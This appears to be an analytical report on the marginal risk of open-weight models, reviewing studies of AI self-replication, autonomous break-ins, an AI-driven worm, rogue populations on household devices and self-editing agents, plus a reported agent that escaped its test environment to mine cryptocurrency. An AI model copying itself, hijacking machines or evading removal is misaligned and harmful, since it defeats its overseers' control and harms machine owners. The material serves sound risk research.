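Repairs were still under way in October, when researchers disclosed so many critical flaws in widely used software that people called the month "Black October". Earlier that month, Lambert had argued that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos Preview had leaked in April, with more attacks but no sudden collapse. By 30 October, Lambert largely stood by this but was nervous about it and no longer sure that "fine" was the right word. The argument can't be settled by counting disclosures, because the count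 doesn't show whether people found the flaws with open or closed models, or how many of them attackers had already used.

Publishing a fix can also help attackers before it protects users. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) describes an experiment in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that the browser's developers had published but not yet sent to users.

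The delay gave defenders time to start preparing but did not stop hacking ability from reaching the public. Hacking is also an easier case than loss of control, because programmers can find and fix software flaws one at a time, while specialists still disagree about which model behaviours would count as a serious warning.

### A delay does not remove a fixed danger threshold

One objection to relying on the lag is that open models eventually reach every ability closed models have now. If some level of ability is dangerous in itself, the lag only delays open models in reaching it.

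Suppose the chance of a disaster is 2% a year once open models pass such a threshold. A six-month delay avoids about one percentage point of risk in total. After that, the risk is 2% every year, no matter how far ahead closed models are, unless defenders have used the delay to reduce it.

If expert-level advice is what makes a model dangerous, slightly better advice from a closed model may add little to the risk of biological weapons. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) cites tests that OpenAI ran before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. On practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, the open model scored 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's closed frontier model, and the best models of both kinds were within five points of human experts' estimated score.

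*Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that AI capabilities improve gradually, so the first AI-assisted attacks should be only a little worse than ordinary ones, and governments will react strongly to them. The essay concedes that bioterrorism is rare and AI progress is fast, so there might be no small attack before a large one becomes possible. A ban after an attack would also come too late to stop people from using weights they had already downloaded.

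### Old weights can gain new abilities

The other objection is that a lag measured on release day may not last, because people can improve the model afterwards. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. That September OpenAI introduced o1, a closed model that wrote out long chains of reasoning before answering. In *OpenAI o1, Llama 4, and AlphaZero of LLMs*, Nesov (2024) observed that open models such as Llama 3.1 405B did not seem capable of dangerous thinking, but warned that this could be misleading. OpenAI had apparently used post-training, the training that follows the long initial stage, to give this reasoning ability to a model of similar strength. Others might learn to do the same with weights they already had.

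In February 2025, researchers published about a thousand worked examples that brought out a latent ability in a smaller open model. The method should also work on Llama 3.1 405B, at very low cost compared with the original training. A safety test in July 2024 could not have measured this ability because nobody yet knew how to bring it out.

This upgrade made little practical difference because DeepSeek had released R1, an open model that already reasoned at length and was much cheaper to run, in January 2025. If DeepSeek had kept R1 closed, a retrained Llama could have become the best open reasoning model. Stopping new releases would therefore not stop open models from improving, since people could keep applying new methods to the weights they had.

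Z.ai's work shows how large these gains can be. *GLM-5.3* (noze, 2026) quotes Z.ai's announcement that GLM-5.3 used the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that every improvement came from post-training. So the base of the model that alarmed security specialists in the autumn was already public in June. Z.ai has far more expertise and computing power than most people who download its models, so this doesn't show that a hobbyist could have done the same. A better harness can also improve a model's performance without changing its weights. AISI made no special effort to do this in its tests, so it thinks it probably underestimated open models slightly.

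Some people therefore want developers and regulators to judge a release by how much computation went into training the model and how accurately it predicts text. These measures change less after release than scores on practical tasks, but they are poor guides to any specific danger, and a limit based on them would come too late for the capable models already public.

### Absolute and relative danger

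Proponents of the lag argument can answer both objections by saying that the risk depends on a model's strength relative to its opponents. An open model that reaches today's frontier next year will face defenders with next year's closed models. Methods that improve old weights usually improve new ones too, so the defenders keep their lead. Some safety researchers argue on these grounds that the world is better off if the most powerful developers keep their models under control, even if weaker uncontrolled models exist, because the controlled ones can block attacks and compete for resources. On this view, the gap in ability matters more than the lag in months, and a three-month lag will mean a larger gap if AI progress speeds up.

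The argument that defenders will have better models than the open ones works best for harms that involve a long contest against active opponents. To take over from humans, an AI would have to acquire huge amounts of computing power and outmanoeuvre companies and governments with better models, so an open model that was well behind would probably lose. The argument works badly for harms where a single success is enough and a better model can't help defenders in time. Instructions for a biological weapon are the standard example, since they take very little computing power to produce, and a defender's better model cannot quickly protect people who have already been infected.

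Rogue agents fall somewhere in between. To find a host, an agent has to breach only one poorly run machine, and many owners don't update their software even as the best defences improve. The skill required is therefore roughly fixed, and open models will reach it if they haven't already. To keep spreading while cloud companies and security firms hunt for it, the agent has to stay ahead of defenders who may have stronger models, though these help only if the defenders use them. The lag is therefore a fairly good reason to doubt that an open model will be the first to take over from humans, but it does little to show that open models couldn't keep running on neglected machines.

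## Whether open models can copy themselves to other machines

To run on a neglected machine, an agent first has to put a working copy of itself there. Researchers have tested open models for this ability since 2024. In the first experiments, the models copied themselves onto machines they had permission to use. By May 2026, the best open model in one study could break into a deliberately vulnerable machine and install itself there in a third of the attempts it did not refuse. There is much less evidence about defended machines.

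### What a replication test measures

Setting up a working copy of an agent on another machine takes five stages:

1. Find a machine with enough memory and disk space.
2. Gain the power to run programs on it, by renting it, logging in with valid details or breaking in.
3. Copy the weights and harness across, or download the weights from a public site.
4. Install the serving software and load the weights.
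5. Start the harness and check that the copy responds.

Researchers usually complete some of these stages for the agent and test it on the rest, so the same success rate can represent very different achievements. If they give the agent access to the machine, it only has to complete stages 3 to 5, which are ordinary system administration. An agent that has to gain access itself must also get past the machine's defenses, and its chances then depend heavily on how well the owner runs the machine.

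Tests also differ in what counts as success. Usually, the new copy has to answer a message. A copy can do that and still be unable to do anything useful, so some researchers also check whether it can make another copy.

The success rates below come mainly from trials in which researchers told the agent to replicate or gave it a task that is part of replicating. They show what a model can do but not whether it would try unprompted, so in the damage formula they help estimate H, the chance that a rogue agent secures somewhere to run, but not R, the chance that an agent goes rogue.

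### The Fudan University studies

The first widely noticed results came from Fudan University in Shanghai. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, tested two open models, Meta's Llama 3.1-70B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. They chose open models because an agent built on a closed model would still depend on the developer's servers after copying itself.

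Each model had a harness, access to its own files and an instruction to start a second running copy of itself. Qwen succeeded in nine of its ten trials and Llama in five of ten. Neither model refused in any trial. In three trials, Llama failed to identify what a copy needed, and in some of these it started a dummy server and treated that as the copy's model. In another failed trial, an agent responded to a suspected conflict between two programs by shutting down its own model server, which ended the run.

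These rates come from trials in which the agent copied itself within a single isolated computer that had enough processors for two copies. This was easier than moving to another machine, because the agent didn't have to reach a new machine or persuade anyone to give it access. Pan and colleagues had first run the experiment on two computers on a local network, and the agent copied itself from one to the other, but they give no success rate for that version.

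The team's next study, *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (Pan, Dai and colleagues, 2025), was larger and somewhat more demanding. It tested 32 open models in ten trials each. The agent now had to request a separate simulated machine from a login service modelled on Google's cloud, then set itself up there. The researchers supplied valid login details, so the agent only had to use the service correctly, not get round it.

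Eleven of the 32 models succeeded at least once. The best two, Mistral-Large-2411 and Qwen2.5-32B, each succeeded in seven trials out of ten. Qwen2.5-14B, which can run on a mid-range personal computer, succeeded in three. These rates are rough because each model had only ten trials. Seven successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 89%. There is stronger evidence that more capable models replicate more often. Success rates had a correlation of 0.69 with scores on LiveBench, a general test of ability, and no model with an average score below 39 succeeded. Some of the successful models had been public since mid-2024.

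Pan and colleagues at Fudan University presented their results as a correction to OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which had reported that their own models could do few of the tasks involved in replication. The Fudan team suspected that the companies had underestimated their models by using weaker harnesses. That may be right, but the team didn't run the companies' models through its own test, so it couldn't tell how much of the gap came from the harness and how much from its tasks being easier.

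Many readers objected that copying files proves little when the agents have already been given access. The agents typed commands, moved a folder, installed missing software and read error messages, and a competent programmer could have written a short script to do the same. A September 2025 study, described in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, made the related point that being able to copy itself doesn't make an agent dangerous unless it also has suitable goals, tools and access, and can persist.

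The objection is a good answer to the claim that these models had crossed a "red line". But the experiments showed more than a script would have, because the agents worked out the steps themselves and recovered from errors nobody had scripted. This is evidence that open models could carry out the later stages of replication by 2024, at least in a tidy environment. The experiments provide almost no evidence about how an agent would obtain a machine.

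### RepliBench and separate skills

RepliBench, a 2025 benchmark from the UK AI Security Institute, instead breaks replication into separate skills. Its 20 task groups cover obtaining weights and computing power, setting up a copy on that computing power, and keeping access to it. They include tasks the Fudan tests left out, such as passing a financial company's identity checks and buying time on a cloud service.

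The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) gives results for 11 of the 20 groups. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two frontier models were above 60%. The leading models did best at simplified versions of the early stages (obtaining money and computing power) and worst at setting up copies and keeping access. The Institute concluded that models at that time were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

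RepliBench tests skills separately rather than in one full run, so its scores don't measure a model's chance of replicating. An agent that does well on each skill can still fail when it has to combine them, because an early mistake may spoil a later stage. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a closed Anthropic model, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task groups, but a task counted as solved if the model managed it at least once in ten tries. If every try has the same independent chance of success, a 7% chance per try is enough to score 50%. A real agent might be able to retry after a failed installation, but not after a bank has flagged its account.

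*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) counted the March 2025 Fudan study as weak evidence that models can replicate and RepliBench as weak evidence that they can't. Under the paper's rules, this conflict made the whole question "speculative", a label that grades the quality of the evidence rather than the likelihood of replication. The paper also noted that neither study showed an agent replicating for long against realistic obstacles, such as having to acquire resources and avoid detection.

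Much of this conflict arises because the studies tested different stages of self-copying. The Fudan agents were given a machine and only had to set themselves up on it, whereas RepliBench also tested whether models could get and keep one. A model could therefore pass the Fudan test and fail much of RepliBench. Uuk and colleagues also searched for studies only up to August 2025, so their verdict doesn't cover any experiment that combined the stages.

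### Palisade's test of a full run

In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, published on 7 May 2026, Air, Volkov and colleagues at Palisade Research required agents to break into a machine before copying anything to it. Each run had eight milestones. The first four covered the break-in, from finding the vulnerable application to gaining full administrative control of the machine. The other four were finding the weights, transferring them, starting the serving software and getting a reply from the new copy. A run counted as a success only if the copy replied.

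The researchers tested four open models from Alibaba's Qwen family and six closed models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The closed models had no access to their own weights, so they copied the weights of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B instead. The test therefore measured the closed models' skill at breaking into machines and installing a model, not self-replication in the strict sense.

| Model | Type | Runs | Runs not refused | Working copies | Success, refusals excluded | Success, refusals counted |
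|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | Open | 59 | 48 | 16 | 33% | 27% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | Open | 124 | 47 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Open | 31 | 31 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | Open | 26 | 25 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Closed | 40 | 36 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Closed | 43 | 37 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4 | Closed | 36 | 36 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
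| GPT-5.4 | Closed | 82 | 36 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| GPT-5.1 | Closed | 127 | 85 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5 | Closed | 50 | 47 | 0 | 0% | 0% |

Air and colleagues lead with success rates that exclude refusals, but including refusals changes how the models compare. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B made nine working copies, which is 19% of the 47 runs in which it attempted the task but 7% of all 124 runs, because it refused the other 77. GPT-5.4's rate falls from 33% to 15% when refusals are included. Qwen3.6-27B refused less often, so its rate falls only from 33% to 27%, which is nearly twice GPT-5.4's.

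Which rate applies depends on the case. The rate without refusals is the better estimate for a fire-and-forget attack with an open model, because an attacker can remove the refusals from the weights. The lower rate is better for a closed model, since the developer's refusals stay in place unless a customer finds a way past them. Neither rate fits an unprompted departure well. A model that refuses an instruction to break into a server might behave differently if the same step came up during an ordinary job, and the study doesn't test that.

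The rates are also imprecise. With 48 unrefused runs, the true rate for Qwen3.6-27B could plausibly be anywhere from 22% to 47%, and the rate for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B could be from 10% to 33%. There are too few runs to show that the smaller model replicates better, especially as the two models used different harnesses. Opus 4.6's lead is much too large to be sampling error, though it also used a different harness.

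### Where the runs failed

For most models, breaking into these targets was easier than producing a working copy there. Excluding runs where the model refused, GPT-5 gained full control of the machine in 45 of 47 runs and GPT-5.1 in 77 of 85, but neither ever produced a working copy. GPT-5 transferred the weights in 20 runs but never got the serving software to start.

The open models failed at different points. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B gained control of the machine in 30 of the 47 runs it did not refuse. The researchers had split the task between two agents so that neither would run out of working memory, and half of those 30 runs ended when the first agent had to hand the copying over to the second. Whenever the model transferred the weights, it produced a working copy. Qwen3.6-27B gained control in 28 of 48 runs and transferred the weights in 27 of them, but the copy started in only 16.

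This looks odd beside the Fudan results, where much older models installed themselves up to 90% of the time. The difference is probably because the Fudan agents had an easier installation. Their files included ready-made scripts for starting the model, and the researchers had designed the whole project folder to be copied. According to Air and colleagues, most failures after the handover in their test came from working memory filling up or transfers timing out, rather than a lack of ability. If so, a better harness would raise the success rates without changing the weights.

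Success rates rose quickly from one model generation to the next. The rate was 6% for Anthropic's Opus 4, released in May 2025, 16% for Opus 4.5, released that November, and 81% for Opus 4.6, released the following February. OpenAI's models went from 0% in August 2025 to 33% in March 2026. Among the open models, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B made four working copies, while its predecessor of the same size made none. An open model matched GPT-5.4 on this test within about two months of GPT-5.4's release, but none came near Opus 4.6.

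Open release adds to the risk here even if the agent that goes rogue runs on a closed model, because that agent could set up an open-weight successor. In this study, the closed model Opus 4.6 was better at this than any open model. In most successful runs, the agent copied the weights from the machine it started on. In a few, it worked out that the same weights were on the hosting site Hugging Face and downloaded them from there, although nobody had suggested it. Opus 4.6 did this most often.

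### From one copy to the next

Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could attack another machine and copy itself again. They saved the state of a successful copy, started it up and pointed it at a new target with a different weakness. Excluding runs where it refused, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 10 of 114 runs at the second step (9%) and 6 of 94 at the third (6%). It refused 327 times at the third step, and including those refusals lowers the success rate there to about 1%.

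Each of these rates is the chance of success once the previous step has worked. If an agent got one attempt at each step, with no refusals, its chance of completing all three would be about 19% × 9% × 6%, or one in a thousand. An agent that could retry after a failure, or one built on a stronger model, would do better.

In a separate demonstration, the researchers rented four machines from cloud companies in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. They started Qwen3.6-27B on the first machine and left it alone. The model broke into the second machine and installed a copy of itself there. That copy did the same to the third machine, and the next copy did the same to the fourth. The researchers stopped the run there, after 2 hours and 41 minutes, with the last copy working and able to continue. This shows that the process can work across the real internet as well as inside a simulated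 network, but one run is not enough to estimate how often it would succeed.

### The limits of the Palisade result

The targets were easy to break into. Each ran a web application that the researchers had written for the test, with one simple, common flaw. The machines had none of the usual protections, such as a web firewall or software that detects intruders, and nobody was monitoring them. Once inside the application, the agent could find login details for the whole machine, which real web applications rarely expose. An attacker on a real network would usually need several more steps to gain that access.

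The researchers also gave the agent the name of its target, which had suitable processors and enough free disk space for the weights, about 119 gigabytes for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. Few servers on the internet have such processors. Air and colleagues think that finding one that is both reachable and weak enough is probably the main bottleneck for replication in the wild, but their study doesn't measure this.

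Outside experts made similar points to Live Science, saying that moving a large model around a monitored company network would probably create a lot of suspicious traffic. Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence described the agents' work as a series of fairly standard intrusion tasks. He considered it infeasible at present for a model as powerful as Claude Mythos to replicate this way, because of the hardware it would need. That argument is strong for frontier models but weaker for Qwen3.6-27B, whose weights take up 27 to 54 gigabytes, depending on how precisely each is stored. Suspicious traffic would also reveal an agent only if someone were monitoring the network.

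Finally, the researchers told the agents to break in and replicate. That instruction is realistic for a fire-and-forget attack, where the attacker would give it too. But the experiment provides little evidence about an unprompted departure, where the agent would have to arrive at the plan by itself.

Other features of the study may have made the models look weaker than they are. The researchers used general-purpose harnesses, didn't tailor their instructions to particular open models, and didn't fine-tune the models for replication. A determined attacker could improve on all three.

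An agent with a low success rate per machine could also still have a good chance of finding somewhere to run if it tries many machines. With a 1% chance against each suitable machine, it would have a 95% chance of at least one success after 300 attempts if the attempts were independent. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, since an agent that can't defeat a common protection would fail on every machine that has it. Hundreds of attempts would also give defenders hundreds of chances to notice. Even so, a low success rate per machine is weak evidence that H is low. The number of weak machines an agent can find matters at least as much, and the Palisade study does not establish that number.

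### Newer models and smaller machines

Later work has looked at whether an agent needs a server with expensive GPUs at all. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, published by Anthropic in October, studied cheap internet-connected devices such as off-brand Android TV boxes and smart ovens. These devices far outnumber GPU servers, so an agent that could use them would find a host much more easily.

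In tests, a model with 9 billion weights got a language model running on eight of nine types of hardware. Models with 30 billion weights or fewer could complete many of the individual steps of replication but made mistakes when combining them. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and stronger models could complete the whole process in simplified tests.

The tests were substantially simplified. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports that the researchers had removed some security steps. Saxton (2026), in *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*, describes a test on eight simulated Android devices, cut off from the internet, in which GLM-5.2 reached all eight in four of five trials. The researchers had left a way into the devices that required no password. They describe the results as an upper bound and say they do not yet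 have a full rogue replicator.

As in the Palisade study, the agents faced weak targets, and four successes in five trials is a very small sample. The two results also can't be compared to measure progress between May and October, because the tasks and hardware were different. The newer work does show that an open model from June 2026 could carry out the full sequence on a kind of machine that earlier experiments had not covered.

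The models that have the skill to copy themselves are still not the ones that fit the hardware. GLM-5.2 can do the whole job but is not one of the small models that might run on a TV box. When the Anthropic team spread a model with 26 billion weights across 15 TV boxes, at about $55 each, it produced 0.39 tokens (word fragments) a second, according to Saxton. That is about 1,400 tokens, or roughly a thousand English words, an hour. An agent that slow could persist and might eventually copy itself, but it would do poorly against defenders who were actively looking for it.

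Zhou and Freeman expected small models to match GLM-5.2's replication ability by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate, and thought small replicators might be possible soon afterwards. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, likewise describes the danger as months away and the models involved as cheap and freely available. Zhou and Freeman's forecast extends a trend in simplified tests, which may leave out protections that real devices have. If the forecast is right, the shortage of suitable GPU servers will no longer be much of an obstacle, and the chance of finding a host will depend mostly on how many household devices are unprotected.

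## Whether copied models could keep running and spread

A copy that starts on an unprotected device may stop the next time someone unplugs it. Rogue agents can last only if they gain new machines at least as fast as they lose old ones. In a 2026 experiment, agents running on an open model spread for a week across a network of deliberately vulnerable computers. Models small enough for household devices are still slow and error-prone. Some agents can spread without copying a model to each machine, so open weights matter much less for them.

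### What a population needs after its first copy

Because an open model's weights are free to download, the main continuing problem for a rogue population of copies is hardware. Each copy needs memory and processor time for as long as it runs, and it has to survive crashes, restarts and deliberate attempts to remove it. When AISI tested models with RepliBench, keeping access to hardware was one of their weaker skills.

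An agent can rent hardware, hijack it or receive it from a sympathiser. If, for illustration, one suitable chip costs $2 an hour to rent, each copy that rents a chip has to earn about $1,440 a month to pay for it. People have let agents try to earn money through odd jobs, prediction markets and new cryptocurrencies. Many attempts fail and some succeed, but it is hard to tell the successes from advertising. Agents may also try to make money without being asked. Live Science mentions a December 2025 study by scientists linked to Alibaba, in which an experimental agent broke out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission.

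Hijacked machines cost the agent nothing, but their owners can switch them off, reset them or clean them. Whether a population of copies survives this depends on how quickly it spreads. If it would double every three days without interference, it would grow by about 26% a day and shrink only if faults, owners and defenders together removed more than about 21% of the copies each day. If they removed 10% a day, the population would still double every five or six days.

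Removal can also be temporary. In 2021, police from eight countries seized servers behind Emotet, a large network of hijacked computers, and within a year it was spreading again. Emotet had criminals who could rebuild it, whereas a population of rogue AI models would have to rebuild itself from whichever copies the defenders had missed.

### The Toronto worm

The most direct evidence about spread comes from *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026), in which a team led from the University of Toronto built a worm that runs an open model on the machines it captures. The worm works out a separate approach for each machine it meets, rather than carrying a fixed set of attacks as an ordinary worm does.

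The model is small enough to run on a single graphics processor (GPU). When the worm takes over a machine with a GPU, it installs the model there. That machine then does the reasoning for copies of the worm on machines too weak to run the model. The worm never contacts an AI company, so no developer could cut off its access to the model.

Guan and colleagues released the worm 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines and left it alone for seven days each time. The network mixed Linux servers, Windows computers and internet-connected devices, and the researchers had given each machine weaknesses common on real company networks. On average, the worm correctly identified 31.3 weaknesses, gained elevated access to 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or 62% of the network. (The paper also reports that the worm exploited 73.8% of the network, but that figure matches 23.1 divided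 by the 31.3 weaknesses. Dividing by the 33 machines gives 70%.) The longest chain of copies ran to seven generations, and the average was 5.1.

Going from one machine to about 21 takes a little over four doublings, or one doubling every day and a half. The worm may have spread faster early on, since it would soon run short of new targets on a 33-machine network.

These chains are much longer than Palisade's results would suggest. In Palisade's tests, an open model with one attempt at each step had roughly a one-in-a-thousand chance of completing three copies in a row. The Toronto worm could choose among many targets and keep trying for a week, which is closer to a real outbreak. It also had a harness designed for the job. Guan and colleagues argue that earlier researchers underrated small models. They say these models reason well enough but lack detailed technical knowledge, and that a harness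 can supply much of it when needed. In their tests, the worm read published warnings and used them to exploit three flaws that became public in 2026, after the model's training data ended. A developer who tested the model without a harness before release could easily have missed this ability.

The figure of 20.4 counts copies of the agent, many of which had no model of their own. Guan and colleagues note that the worm has no single point of control, because several captured machines may hold the model. But if defenders removed every machine with a GPU, the remaining copies would have no model to use. The worm's survival therefore depends more on the number of captured GPUs than on the number of infected machines.

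The researchers also deliberately left out features that would have made the worm harder to detect, and did not tell it to cover its tracks. Its survival for a week under those conditions is poor evidence of how long it would last against people hunting for it, though an attacker would not hold back in the same way. Because the team built the worm to spread, the experiment tells us far more about fire-and-forget attacks than about models that escape unprompted. For fire-and-forget attacks, it is strong evidence that an open model can keep a population of copies running on a badly maintained network.

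### Household devices as hosts

Using household devices would ease the shortage of GPUs. Zhou and Freeman note that a population of copied models running on them would have no central point where anyone could shut it off. They expect the population to grow slowly, taking days to double.

Their best-known results fall short of self-replication because the model that did the installing was not the model that ended up on the device. In the hardware test, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-9B installed Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. In the test on eight simulated Android devices, GLM-5.2 also installed Llama 3.1 8B. GLM-5.2 itself stayed on an outside server throughout, according to a Taiwanese news report, 林 (2026), *Anthropic測AI跨裝置複製，電視盒與雲端實驗各做到哪一步？*.

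Within those limits, GLM-5.2 was reliable. *要什么英伟达，你家的电视盒子也能跑大模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology outlet 差评, reports that it completed 39 of 40 installations over five trials. Three smaller open models, including Qwen3.5-9B, did not get any device running in the same test, 林 reports. Qwen3.5-9B could do the installation when that was its whole task, but not when it also had to find the device and gain access to it.

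Gregory Kurtzer, founder of the Rocky Linux operating system, wrote on X that the experiment "was engineered to succeed". Nolan lists his reasons: Anthropic's test software launched the agents, the agents were instructed to spread, and the target devices required no login. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) adds the complaint that the controlling model ran elsewhere.

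The last objection is the most damaging, since a population that depends on one outside server is neither self-sustaining nor hard to stop. The objection about the missing login is weaker. 林 cites an August 2026 analysis by Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, which found that some Android television boxes ship with the same interface open. Criminals have already used it to add boxes to a network of hijacked devices called Kimwolf. The agents' instructions matter only in cases without an attacker, because an attacker would give the same ones.

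One result suggests that a population of copied models could improve as it spreads. Nolan reports that when small models left notes for later copies, their success at the set-up task rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones. The weights did not change, so an agent could pass on what it had learned without retraining.

The remaining obstacle is that the models with enough skill are far too large to run on such devices. 爱范儿's *AI学会“寄生繁殖”了，Anthropic用15台破电视盒子养活大模型* (2026), another Chinese report, puts the limit for a group of them at about 30 billion weights. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion, according to Sivesind (2026) in *Alert*. Anthropic's team needed 15 TV boxes to run a model with 26 billion weights, and at that ratio GLM-5.2 would need about 430.

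A model small enough to run on one cheap computer makes elementary mistakes. Saxton ran a model with a billion weights on a home computer with 4 gigabytes of memory, as much as one television box has, and gave it a list of three devices it could control. It followed several rules, then tried to switch on a garage light that wasn't on the list and didn't exist.

The forecast that small models will catch up by the end of 2026 assumes that they keep gaining 13.7 points a year on a general index of ability, which 爱范儿 gives as their past rate. A general index may be a poor guide to whether a model can combine all the steps. A newer small model completing the eight-device test would be much better evidence than a higher index score. Even then, the model would have to do the work while running on the devices themselves, at the speed they allow.

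### What fifteen television boxes can do

The 15-box demonstration gives an idea of that speed. Each box held part of Google's Gemma 4 model. To produce each token, the first box did its share of the calculation and passed the result to the second, and so on. 差评 explains that the boxes spent most of the time waiting for other boxes to finish.

At 0.39 tokens a second, the group can write about 33,700 tokens a day. At three English words to every four tokens, that is roughly 25,000 words, or 50 pages. The table extends this to two million boxes, a number picked to represent a very large outbreak, on the assumption that they all work in groups of 15 at the measured speed.

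| | One group of 15 boxes | Two million boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Groups | 1 | about 133,000 |
| Tokens a second | 0.39 | about 52,000 |
| Tokens a day | about 34,000 | about 4.5 billion |
| English words a day | about 25,000 | about 3.4 billion |

Two million boxes would thus generate about as much text as a thousand chatbot conversations running at 50 tokens a second, an ordinary speed for a hosted service. If each group worked on several tasks at once, the boxes would be idle less often and the total could be several times higher, though no single task would finish sooner.

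A group this slow could still do jobs that have no deadline. Each copy would take about 11 minutes to write a 200-word message, so the whole population could write nearly 17 million different messages a day. A copy could also, in principle, set up another copy. If that took 100 steps and the agent wrote 200 tokens at each step, the writing would take about 14 hours. Reading error messages and retrying failed steps would add more time, which is consistent with an estimate that the population would double every few days.

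The agent could not react quickly, since it would write only about 18 words in the minute a defender needs to change a password. It would also be too slow for long reasoning, because a task that needs a million tokens would take a month. Extra groups help only with work that can be divided among them. A population of this kind might send a great deal of fraudulent mail, but it could not outthink a security team actively working against it or compete with a company running a frontier model on proper hardware.

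The groups would also be fragile. If each box had a 5% chance of going offline on any given day, the chance that all 15 would stay on would be about 46%, so more than half the groups would lose a member every day. Software can reassign the missing box's share of the model to another device, but the agent needs a spare device and has to keep track of which ones are still working. Models that fit on fewer boxes would be disrupted less often and run faster.

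### Reasons to doubt that a population would spread far

The case against a large outbreak rests mainly on visible transfers, scarce hardware and competition from ordinary malware.

A model with 26 billion weights takes up about 13 gigabytes at half a byte per weight, and a home connection that uploads 10 megabits a second would take about three hours to send it. A company might well notice such a transfer, but few households monitor their networks. The Toronto worm also doesn't need a large transfer for every machine it infects, because it installs the model only on those with a GPU.

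A shortage of GPUs is harder for a rogue population to overcome. The Toronto network included GPUs because the researchers put them there. If weakly defended GPU machines are as hard to find on the real internet as Palisade's researchers suspect, a population could infect many ordinary computers without gaining much reasoning capacity. The copies would have to share the captured GPUs, so each would wait longer for its turn as their number grew.

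Ordinary malware is a better way to infect machines quickly. WannaCry, a worm that used no AI, encrypted hundreds of thousands of systems within days in 2017. An AI population that started on one group of 15 television boxes and doubled every three days would have fewer than 5,000 boxes after 25 days. It would need about 17 doublings, or 51 days, to reach two million. A criminal who only wants many hijacked machines has little reason to put a language model on each one.

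Fast, very destructive worms already exist without open-weight models, which limits how much open weights add to the risk. NotPetya, a worm from 2017, caused more than $10 billion in damage. But ordinary malware needs little computing power partly because it can't adapt. WannaCry, another 2017 worm, relied on a flaw for which a patch had been available for months, and installing the patch blocked that route. Guan and colleagues argue that patching one flaw would not protect a network from their worm, because it can look for another. How long a population of AI copies lasts is therefore likely to matter more than how fast it grows. Its slow start would give defenders weeks to act, if someone noticed a few thousand compromised television boxes.

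### Agents that copy only their text files

All of these populations have to put a model on captured hardware. An agent can avoid that by renting access to a model and copying only the files that make it a particular agent. OpenClaw, a free harness that became popular in early 2026, works this way. It keeps the agent's personality, instructions and notes in text files that total about 50 kilobytes. A model with 27 billion weights, stored at one byte each, is roughly half a million times larger.

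Copying such an agent takes little skill. An owner might ask an OpenClaw agent to set up a second copy on a rented server. The agent uses the owner's cloud account to create the server, installs OpenClaw, copies the text files across and starts the program. There are now two agents with the same personality and aims. The owner is still in control at this point, because they asked for the copy and can delete it. They lose control if the agent makes further copies on accounts they don't know about, or if they stop paying attention and nobody else can readily shut the copies down.

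Most of the doubts about agents that carry their own weights don't apply to an agent that calls a model running elsewhere. It can be transferred in about a second and can run on almost any cheap server. It is also hard to notice because it looks like any other web application that sends requests to an AI service. But it always depends on a hosting company, a model supplier and whoever handles its payments, and any of them can cut it off. Moltbunker, a project that advertised hosting for agents with no central gatekeeper, may have been only a cryptocurrency scam, but a working version would remove the dependence on a hosting company.

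The text files are also easy to change, and copies edit their own notes and instructions. Any version that happens to be better at staying online or finding money will produce more copies. Over many generations, these agents could become more persistent even if no model had been trained to persist, whereas computer viruses rarely improve without a programmer's help. No one knows how fast this would happen. The early harms would probably be those of ordinary computer crime, such as scams, spam and stolen computing time.

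The agent could do all of this with a rented closed model, and in early 2026 that was usually the better choice because only the strongest models could keep an agent working for long. But open weights make the agent harder to cut off. If only closed models were available, a handful of developers could refuse to serve it. Many unrelated companies rent out the same open models, so an agent that lost one supplier could move to another and keep its files. If every supplier refused, it could still try to run an open model on its own hardware, where it would face the shortages and low speeds that limit the other populations.

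In the damage formula, open release therefore raises P, the chance that such an agent persists, but has little effect on how many arise. An estimate of marginal risk should count only the agents that would have stopped without an open model to switch to. Their number depends on how well closed developers detect these agents and how often hosting companies check what their customers are running.

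## Whether an open model would act without being told to

Most of the agents in these experiments copied themselves because a person told them to. If agents copy themselves only when told to, open weights make deliberate attacks easier to launch and harder to stop, but they add little risk that a misuse assessment wouldn't already cover. Loss of control is a separate risk only if some agents copy themselves, or get out of control in some other way, while doing a job that didn't call for it. In the damage formula, that risk depends on how large R, the chance that a deployment turns into a rogue agent, is when nobody intended that result.

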